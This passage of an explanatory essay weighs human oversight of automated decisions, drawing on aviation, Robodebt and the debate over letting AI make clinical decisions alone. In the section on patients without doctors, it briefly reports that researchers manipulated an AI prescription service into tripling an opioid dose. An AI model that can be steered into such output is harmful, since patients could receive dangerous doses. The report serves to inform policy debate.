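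These findings do not prove that flying with one pilot at the controls is dangerous, and they could change with better cockpits. Aviation is a useful comparison because the people who wanted to remove a human check had to show that safety would not suffer, and until they could, both pilots stayed. The MASAI trial came close to this approach in medicine by testing whether one radiologist with AI could replace two, but no comparable trial described here removed the remaining radiologist.

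International rules require aviation accident investigations to aim to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Investigators normally publish their final report, so other airlines can fix the same fault. After the crash of Air France Flight 447, the press still blamed the pilots, but the investigation created a public record of what the manufacturer knew.

### Public administration: when citizens have to do the checking

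Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, took the opposite approach to EASA, removing human checks to recover overpaid welfare benefits more cheaply. The scheme used simple automated averaging, not AI.

The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden income while on benefits and to owe money.

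Officials had previously investigated such mismatches by hand and could ask employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the government asked welfare recipients to explain the mismatch, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they couldn't, it could base a debt on their averaged income. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the department had handled about 20,000 cases a year by hand and planned to handle about 783,000 in 2016–17.

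The Royal Commission's 2023 report on Robodebt called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to the report, the government had expected to save about A$4.77 billion. It saved about A$406 million and spent about A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million.

The original forecast left out the work that checking still required after officials stopped doing it, and a hospital could make the same mistake. Welfare recipients spent their own time searching for payslips, which did not appear in the department's budget. The government also had to pay large refunds to correct its errors.

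The averaging was also unlawful, so having a person check each case would not necessarily have prevented the harm. An official applying the same average by hand would have produced the same false debt, but more slowly. A check would have helped if the official had the authority and time to ask for the real fortnightly figures.

Few people faced consequences. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct, but it could not sanction those who had left. No official had to vouch for an individual debt before the letter went out, so recipients had nobody to ask about who had decided they owed money.

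### When a signature protects anyone

The table compares the four fields on the same points.

| Field | Who signs or commands | What that person must have done | Cost of checking | What follows an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The lawyer who files the document | Checked that each authority exists and supports the argument | Minutes per citation, hours for a long brief | A warning, costs, a fine or professional discipline; the client may lose the case |
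| Engineering | The engineer who seals the plans | Directed the work throughout | Often close to redoing the calculations | Possible loss of licence and liability |
| Aviation | The pilot in command | Monitored the flight, kept to duty limits and passed regular tests | Constant attention, with seconds to act in an emergency | An investigation aimed at prevention |
| Robodebt | Nobody for an individual debt | Nothing for an individual case | Low for the department, high for the recipient | Refunds years later; few penalties for officials |

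A signature protects people only if the signer has the skill and time to find the errors. Radiologists train for years and have to show that they are competent, but the rules on oversight don't require hospitals to leave enough time for a real check. The time needed for checking also varies more in medicine than in law. A doctor can compare a drug dose in an AI draft with the patient's record in seconds, whereas a radiologist confirming that an X-ray is clear has to read the whole image.

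The signer must also be able to stop the work. An engineer can withhold her seal and a captain can refuse to take off. Doctors mostly have this authority on paper too, but it is weaker in practice if a radiologist risks losing her contract by refusing to sign hurried reports.

Someone else has to notice when the signer hasn't checked. Opposing lawyers do this in court, and examiners do it in flight simulators. In medicine, a second reader sometimes does it, and some hospitals audit a sample of reports. Without these checks, an error may be discovered only when the patient falls ill, which took fourteen months in the X-ray case. By then it can be hard to tell whether the reader was careless or the image was difficult to read.

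Finally, the people who set the signer's working conditions must also face the consequences. English judges now ask about the conduct of law firm heads, and aviation regulators hold airlines to limits on their pilots' hours. Medicine largely fails to meet this condition. Medical boards can discipline a radiologist but usually not the managers who cut her reading time, although a patient may be able to sue the hospital.

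If the tool signs the report alone, nobody can meet these conditions for that patient. The hospital is then much like an airline that wants to fly with one pilot at the controls. It could accept the same burden of proof and show that patients will be at least as safe without the radiologist before it removes her.

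## The arguments for and against leaving clinical decisions to AI

Regulators kept two pilots at the controls because researchers could not show that one would be as safe. In medicine, however, four writers argue that a doctor who checks an AI's decisions may soon make care less safe. Their opinion article, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026. The four are Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania and former White House adviser on health policy; Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow at the same university; Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist; and Khosla's son Neal, who runs Curai Health, an online clinic that treats patients with AI.

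### The case for letting AI decide alone

As an argument for substitution, their case runs roughly as follows:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks (gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease), and it will keep improving.
2. When AI alone does better than people alone, it also does better than people and AI together.
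3. As AI improves, a physician who checks its work will therefore probably make the results worse.
4. Doctors and hospitals owe patients the best result available.
5. AI should therefore perform these tasks alone.

Emanuel and his co-authors state the first three steps. The last two are a reconstruction, because the article predicts autonomous care and urges policymakers to prepare for it but does not say that hospitals must adopt it. Emanuel comes closer to saying so in an *Atlantic* essay. The Blaze's *AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does* (2026) quotes his warning that people who ignore the evidence "could hold untold numbers of Americans back from better health".

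Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the main studies behind the claim about the five tasks.

| System and task | AI | Physicians | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE, drawing out patients' complaints | 97% favourable ratings | 50% | 159 simulated consultations |
| OpenAI's o3, putting the correct diagnosis first | 60% | 15.9% | 377 complex real cases; 20 physicians worked on 302 of them |
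| Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, diagnosing within a budget | Correct about four times as often, at 19.1% lower cost | Comparison group | 56 difficult cases; physicians had no colleagues, textbooks or internet |
| A voice assistant, adjusting insulin | Median of 15 days to the best dose | More than 56 days | Randomised trial in people with type 2 diabetes |

These gaps are large, and it would be hard to explain them all away. But the physicians in the Microsoft study worked under conditions that no hospital would impose on a doctor with a difficult case. Only the insulin trial followed real people through treatment, and it had just 16 patients in each group.

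Emanuel and his co-authors claim that physicians worsen the results of an AI that is better than they are. They rely mainly on the pooled experiments in which human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone. They also cite chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and AI alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and computers by 2017. Chess is a weak comparison, though, because both players can see the whole board, while a doctor or an AI may not know important facts about a patient, such as that the patient takes someone else's tablets.

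In an interview (Southwick, 2026), Ezekiel Emanuel gives the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. Someone reviewing its answers could easily introduce more errors than they corrected, but nobody has shown that an AI is that accurate across ordinary medical decisions. On the complex cases in the table, o3's first diagnosis was wrong 40% of the time.

### A forecast for 2030 and the people who made it

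Owens (2026) reports in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the article predicts superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for real cognitive tasks in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". This forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because one workflow could count as "some". Autonomous eye screening has existed since 2018, although its makers did not have to show that it was superior to a specialist. "Ready" also leaves out regulation, liability and payment. Epocrates notes that payers have no category for care without a clinician, and Emanuel himself says that all three have to be settled before AI care becomes widespread.

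*RFK Jr.'s AI claims spark physician backlash* (Landi, 2026) reports that the consulting firm McKinsey believes AI can already perform 16% to 22% of US outpatient care. In the same week, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said that AI could give patients a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". Even if Kennedy is right, his claim doesn't support autonomous care, because a patient who gets a second opinion still has a doctor.

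Two of the four authors could make money if hospitals accept their argument. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai, which his son runs. The writer Kent Anderson called the article "basically an ad in editorial clothing", according to The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*. The oncologist Vinay Prasad replies that most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend, and he would like someone without a conflict of interest to rebut every such article.

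TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that Khosla has argued for replacing much of doctors' work since at least 2012, and that Emanuel used to tell him this was nonsense. So Khosla probably believes what he says, and Emanuel changed his mind. That makes the charge of advertising a little unfair, but it doesn't show that they chose the studies impartially. Google and Microsoft also helped test their own systems. Someone with nothing to gain could repeat the literature search to see whether the same pattern appears.

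### Simulated patients and real ones

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objects that many of the studies were simulations, many were not blinded, and some do not support the conclusion. The cardiologist Eric Topol similarly called the claim that AI may outperform doctors "unproven" in a post on X. The article acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations and that physicians matched or beat AI in a few recent studies, for example at diagnosing an intermittent heart-rhythm disorder.

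Simulations still have value. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) compares them to medical licensing examinations, which also test reasoning in isolation. But new doctors who pass these examinations then treat patients under supervision for years, and it would be reasonable to require the same of an AI that does well on written cases. According to Owens, a discussion paper the FDA published in August considers assessing generative AI devices much as medicine assesses physicians.

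*Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* makes a more specific objection. People who work on the quality of hospital care have learned that improving a process, such as how well staff follow a guideline, does not always make patients healthier. Ranji's example is the Kenyan trial, in which AI improved diagnoses on paper without a clear effect on recovery. So even if AI performs the task better, patients may not get the best result. The objection applies equally to a physician's review, which hospitals also rarely test against patients' outcomes.

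Emanuel answers that real-world studies are scarce because nobody has settled the regulatory, liability and payment rules researchers need to run them. He also points out that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that he is forecasting another four years ahead. This explains why the evidence is missing, but a hospital would still need it before removing its doctors.

The sharper dispute is over whether AI can get the facts from a patient. Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, replied to the article in *On Straw Men and Doormen*. He agreed that AI will often outperform doctors when given a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in its way. But he argued that patients usually don't know which facts matter, and cited an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case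 than when it received a written summary.

In a reply that Wachter (2026) printed in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Emanuel and Baker-Butler say that the laypeople in that study were describing somebody else's illness. One participant read that the patient had the worst headache of his life but told the AI about a "bad headache". Emanuel and Baker-Butler say a real patient would not have made that mistake. They also cite the AMIE study, in which the AI took a better medical history than physicians did.

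Their criticism is fair, but it also applies to their own example, because AMIE's patients were actors with scripts, who may be more forthcoming than a frightened or embarrassed patient. A man who has had the worst headache of his life might well call it a bad headache because he doesn't want to make a fuss.

The better evidence for leaving clinical decisions to AI is Zeltzer and colleagues' study of 461 real visits. The AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment, and physicians then saw the same patients. Reviewers preferred the AI's recommendations to the physicians', although the physicians had access to the AI's. This answers the objection that AI succeeds only on cases an expert has already organized. However, the study doesn't show whether the physicians read the AI's advice, and it compares the quality of recommendations rather than how well patients recovered.

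A reader's comment on Prasad's post suggests another reason to be careful with the team results. In most of the studies, an expert had already made sure that the case was complete and accurate, so the physician could correct only the AI's reasoning. Real records contain mistakes, and the commenter had seen one that listed a patient as both pregnant and due for prostate-cancer screening. If a doctor's main contribution is to notice such mistakes, she will appear to add nothing in studies with perfect records, although busy doctors often believe incorrect records too.

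### The doorman's other jobs

Wachter also thinks the argument overlooks much of what doctors do. He compares using AI in place of doctors to replacing a building's doorman with an automatic door. The door opens just as well, but nobody takes in parcels, feeds the pets or listens to the residents' complaints, so expensive buildings still employ doormen. Doctors likewise do other work, such as breaking bad news and helping people decide what to do. Lee Schwamm, a physician quoted in The Star's *AI is making doctors answer a question* (2026), says patients with a serious disease need somebody to look them in the eye and tell them whether they have ten years or six months.

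A doctor's other jobs, such as persuading patients to take their medicine, can affect health as well as comfort. If AI alone chose the right drug for 95 of every 100 patients, and 60% of patients took what it prescribed, 57 would get the right treatment. If a doctor using AI chose correctly for only 90 but persuaded 70% to take the drug, 63 would get the right treatment. In this invented example, judging only the accuracy of prescriptions would favor AI alone, even though the doctor using AI gets the right treatment to more patients.

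Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that doctors, unlike doormen, can kill people by making mistakes. They cite estimates that US doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, and that 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions take drugs that are unsuitable for them under guidelines. In their view, keeping the physician involved does more harm through errors than it does good in other ways. These figures are a good reason to want better care, but they don't show that AI should provide it alone, since a doctor using AI might avoid many of the same errors.

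Prasad's stronger reply is that the person who comforts the patient need not be the one who chooses the drug. He imagines that AI and a local oncology nurse with a good bedside manner, who visits patients at home, could be better than a specialist in a cold office. In the invented example, if the nurse persuaded 70 of 100 patients to take the AI's choice, 66 or 67 would get the right treatment, more than with the doctor. Wachter himself suggests that the relationship between doctor and patient may be easier to replace than physicians believe, according to KevinMD's *Gradually then suddenly* (2026).

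However, a nurse may not be able to explain why the AI chose one drug over another, or have the authority to change that choice. Prasad's proposal separates comforting the patient from making the decision, and leaves open who is responsible for it.

### The case for a clinician who answers

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School take up that question in a 2026 commentary in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They accept that AI can match or beat doctors at some diagnoses. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes enough of the commentary to reconstruct the argument:

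1. To choose a treatment is to choose which risks a particular patient should accept, and no single answer is correct for everyone.
2. Someone must answer for that choice, especially if it departs from the guideline.
3. A clinician truly answers for a decision only if she reasoned about it and has a stake in how it turns out.
4. An AI has nothing to lose.
5. No company, hospital or patient could answer for the decision in the clinician's place.
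6. Therefore a clinician has to own the decision.

Parsons and Rodman make every claim here except the one about companies, hospitals and patients, which the conclusion needs. Neither seems to have as much money at stake as the Khoslas, but Rodman has done unrelated work for Google, and both are doctors who argue that doctors will remain necessary.

Parsons and Rodman concede much of diagnosis to AI, so they disagree with Emanuel mainly about treatment. One of the five tasks in the *JAMA* article is prescribing treatment that follows guidelines. Parsons and Rodman think departing from the guideline "is often good medicine", because patients in trials tend to be healthier and have simpler medical problems than the patients doctors usually see.

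An 88-year-old might fall twice after starting a second blood-pressure drug that guidelines recommend, then stop falling once her doctor takes her off it. A study that scored doctors on following guidelines would count the doctor's decision as an error. Other departures from guidelines are real errors, such as prescribing the unsuitable drugs that Emanuel and Baker-Butler mention. Researchers can tell the two apart only by looking at the doctor's reasons and what happened to the patient.

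### Does having something to lose improve decisions?

Parsons and Rodman say that a clinician who must answer for the result "weighs options differently than a system with nothing to lose". That is probably true, but it doesn't always make the clinician's decisions better.

Suppose one in 2,000 patients with a certain kind of headache has a tumour that a scan would find early. A doctor who scans none of them will eventually miss a tumour and may face a lawsuit. A doctor who scans all of them avoids that risk, but 1,999 of every 2,000 patients get a scan they did not need, and some will need further tests for harmless spots. Fear of blame pushes doctors towards the scan whether or not it is good for the patient. An AI that faced no consequences for its mistakes would not be under that pressure, though a company that feared lawsuits could build the same caution into the software.

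The commentary also mentions that a clinician who expects to see a patient again will consider how to preserve the relationship. This could lead her to phone him after a difficult decision, but also to prescribe an antibiotic for a cold because he wants one.

There is little evidence on whether having something to lose helps doctors make better decisions. Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made little difference in Liu and Wu's experiment, but every case had a correct answer, so it provides little evidence about how doctors choose between risks for someone they know. Researchers could learn more by comparing decisions and patients' recoveries in places where doctors face different risks of being sued.

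Holding a clinician responsible for a decision made with AI can also be unfair to her. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recalls a question from Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford. If the AI was right the last 20 times and the physician has learned to trust it, is it fair that she is the one sued when it goes wrong? Parsons and Rodman could answer that she must still reason about the decision herself. That is a good rule if she has enough time, but otherwise she would be blamed for not doing something she had no time to do.

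Patients always have the most to lose, but that doesn't make them good at choosing drugs. Having a stake in a decision is therefore not enough to make it a good one, and it isn't clearly necessary either. The stronger part of the argument is that someone should have thought about the particular patient and be able to explain their choice.

### Could a company or hospital answer instead?

A company can have a stake in clinical decisions because it has money and a reputation to lose, and for a narrow task that stake may be enough. The developer of the autonomous eye-screening system accepts liability for wrong results and can explain where it set the threshold and how often the system is wrong. Patients seem to lose little by not having an individual doctor agonise over the photograph.

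A company has a harder time answering for a treatment that suits one person. If an 88-year-old patient asks why she no longer takes a drug, her doctor can say, "Because you fell twice in March." A company can say how its software treats people like her on average. The software could also output the falls as the reason, but that explanation might have little to do with how it reached the decision.

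The hospital could test the software's reasons directly, though, by running the case again without the two falls. It couldn't do this with a doctor, who would still remember them. If the software still stopped the drug, the falls were probably not decisive. If it continued the drug, and did so in similar cases, the hospital would have fair grounds for giving the falls as the reason.

A hospital that ran such tests, and gave a named clinician the authority to change the plan when the patient objected, could provide much of what Parsons and Rodman want. The clinician would still be answering for a decision she had not made, like the medical director who answers for cancers the software misses. Most patients might accept that for a routine change of dose, but it seems less adequate for a decision to stop trying to cure someone's cancer.

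### A patient who has no doctor

An emergency physician who has joined an AI company argues in the Los Angeles Times article *AI could democratize medicine, but better regulation comes first* (2026) that cost and a shortage of doctors leave many Americans to choose "between AI and nothing". A man who runs out of blood-pressure tablets and cannot get an appointment for three months, for example, would face that choice. The article reports that about one in three Americans already asks chatbots about symptoms or care, that only 1% of people with heart failure receive the recommended combination of drugs, and that the federal government has invited proposals for AI that would manage the disease independently.

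This is the easiest case for substitution, because the AI doesn't need to be better than a doctor. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people in the man's position, 12 would come to serious harm without tablets, four with AI renewals and two with a doctor. The AI would prevent eight of the 12 harms, even though twice as many people would be harmed as with a doctor. Anyone who insists that a clinician must own every decision has to justify leaving those eight people without tablets.

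The argument has limits. According to the same article, researchers manipulated an AI prescription service into tripling an opioid dose, and three times the right dose can be much worse than none. AI is also not always the only alternative to going without treatment. The article notes that people in many countries can get some of these medicines without a prescription, so a state could also let pharmacists supply them.

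An AI service introduced because doctors are scarce may also become a reason not to fix the shortage. Rajiva Gupta, a physician in India, warns in Hindustan Times against AI-only care for people who cannot afford a doctor. Wachter's book describes a possible future in which the best medicine combines clinicians and algorithms while most patients get only the algorithm. It would be harsh to refuse the man his tablets today because that might happen. A regulator could instead permit AI renewals where waits are long, require the service to name a clinician who handles emergencies and complaints, and reconsider the permission when doctors become available.

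### A pianist who has to choose between two treatments

A pianist with cancer can have treatment A or treatment B. With A, 90% of patients survive for five years, but 30% permanently lose feeling in their hands. With B, 86% survive and 5% lose feeling. For every 100 patients, A therefore keeps four more alive for five years than B but leaves 25 more with numb hands.

Let *w* be how bad numb hands would be for her compared with dying, on a scale from 0 to 1. If we simply add up the harms, A is the better choice when:

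**4 > 25 × *w*, or *w* < 0.16**

A retired teacher might put *w* at 0.05 and choose A, while the pianist might put it at 0.3 and choose B. An AI may well estimate the four percentages better than any doctor, but *w* cannot be worked out from them, however accurate they are. Gupta similarly writes that automating diagnosis cannot settle whether a treatment is affordable, tolerable or wanted.

So Parsons and Rodman are right that accuracy cannot settle this choice. But that doesn't mean a doctor should make it, because *w* is the patient's to determine, and either a doctor or an AI could help her do that.

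AMIE was good at asking questions, which gives some reason to think that an AI could do this. But the actors' scripts contained the facts it was looking for. The pianist's values aren't written down, and she may not know them herself until she has talked about what a year without playing would be like. She could do that with an AI at home over several evenings, while a doctor might have ten minutes. But a doctor who has watched other musicians make the choice might ask something that neither the pianist nor the AI would have thought of.

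Doctors and AI can both also steer a patient's choice. A surgeon may favour surgery, but she influences only her own patients. If a developer words a question so that a treatment's effect on survival comes first and numb hands appear in the small print, thousands of patients may lean towards that treatment without knowing why. Researchers could test for this by randomising the order and seeing whether patients choose differently. They could also ask patients a year later whether they regret their choice, and compare those who talked to a doctor with those who used the AI.

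If a pianist chooses a treatment and loses feeling in her hands, the decision was hers, but whoever advised her still has to answer for whether the numbers were right and the questions they asked her were fair. A doctor can do that in person. A company whose AI advised her could do much of it if it kept a record of the conversation and had to show it to her.

### A patient who prefers the AI

Some patients may prefer AI even when they have excellent doctors. John Lantos, a physician and bioethicist, writes that his doctors followed the evidence and offered him choices, and that he feels great after treatment that machines cannot yet provide. But he found the chatbots better than the humans for understanding what was going on. *After the aura* (Lantos) argues that doctors have lost the mystique that came from knowing things patients could not check.

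His experience is unusual, since a physician knows what to ask a chatbot and may notice when the answer is nonsense. He also preferred AI for explanations, but people carried out his treatment. A harder case is a woman who wants the AI to choose her blood-pressure drug without a doctor reviewing the choice. She knows the AI's error rate and has been told who pays if it is wrong.

There is a good argument for letting a patient leave a clinical decision to AI if she wants to. Competent adults may refuse a doctor's advice, even when refusal will probably kill them, so it would be odd to force a doctor's judgement on someone who wants a blood-pressure tablet. Patients' values are usually a reason to keep a clinician, but in this case they are a reason to allow the AI.

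A patient can give up her own right to a conversation with a doctor, but not other people's protection. Somebody still has to record errors and find out whether the same software is harming patients who never agreed to the risk. Her preference for the AI also counts for less if the clinic offers it today and a doctor only in November, because she may only want to avoid the wait.

The same respect for choice protects a man who wants a doctor to decide even though the AI is more accurate. If hospitals always had to give patients the most accurate decision, they would have to overrule him. Few people would accept that, so a patient's entitlement to the best result has to mean that hospitals should offer it. Reasonable people will disagree, separately, about whether his insurer should pay extra for the doctor.

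### What a trial could settle

Better data could settle much of the dispute about performance. Researchers could randomly assign real patients to a physician, a physician with AI, or AI alone with a physician on call for emergencies. They would count deaths, hospital admissions and other harms, and record how often the AI needed help. The internist who wrote The Blaze's article reasonably asks for hard end points, but he also wants the trials to be double-blind and placebo-controlled, and patients would notice whether they were seeing a doctor.

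Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 2% of patients come to harm with a physician using AI, and researchers want to rule out that AI alone raises this by more than half a percentage point. The standard formula for comparing two rates, with the usual 80% chance of success if the two are equally safe, gives:

**(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 12,300 patients in each group**

That is more patients in one group than the whole Kenyan trial enrolled. A developer that updates its software every few months might also have to show that the result still holds. But the cost is small compared with what a national health system would spend on a tool that replaced its doctors' judgement.

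No trial could determine how much harm is worth accepting to keep a person accountable for each decision. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 patients are harmed when a physician uses AI, and 18 when AI decides alone. Someone who cares only about outcomes will choose the AI. Someone else may accept two more harmed patients per 1,000 to keep a physician accountable, although those patients might disagree.

Emanuel told Southwick that people are "a little more forgiving of death by human than death by machine". If this is only a prejudice, it is a poor reason to let more patients die. But people may forgive a doctor partly because she can explain herself, apologise and lose her licence. In that case, they might become more forgiving of AI if a hospital or company were properly accountable for it. Researchers could test this by telling only some people about such an arrangement. The size of the difference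 in harm also matters. If AI alone harmed five patients in 1,000 and a physician using AI harmed 20, it would be very hard to justify the harm to the other 15 by saying that somebody could explain it to them.
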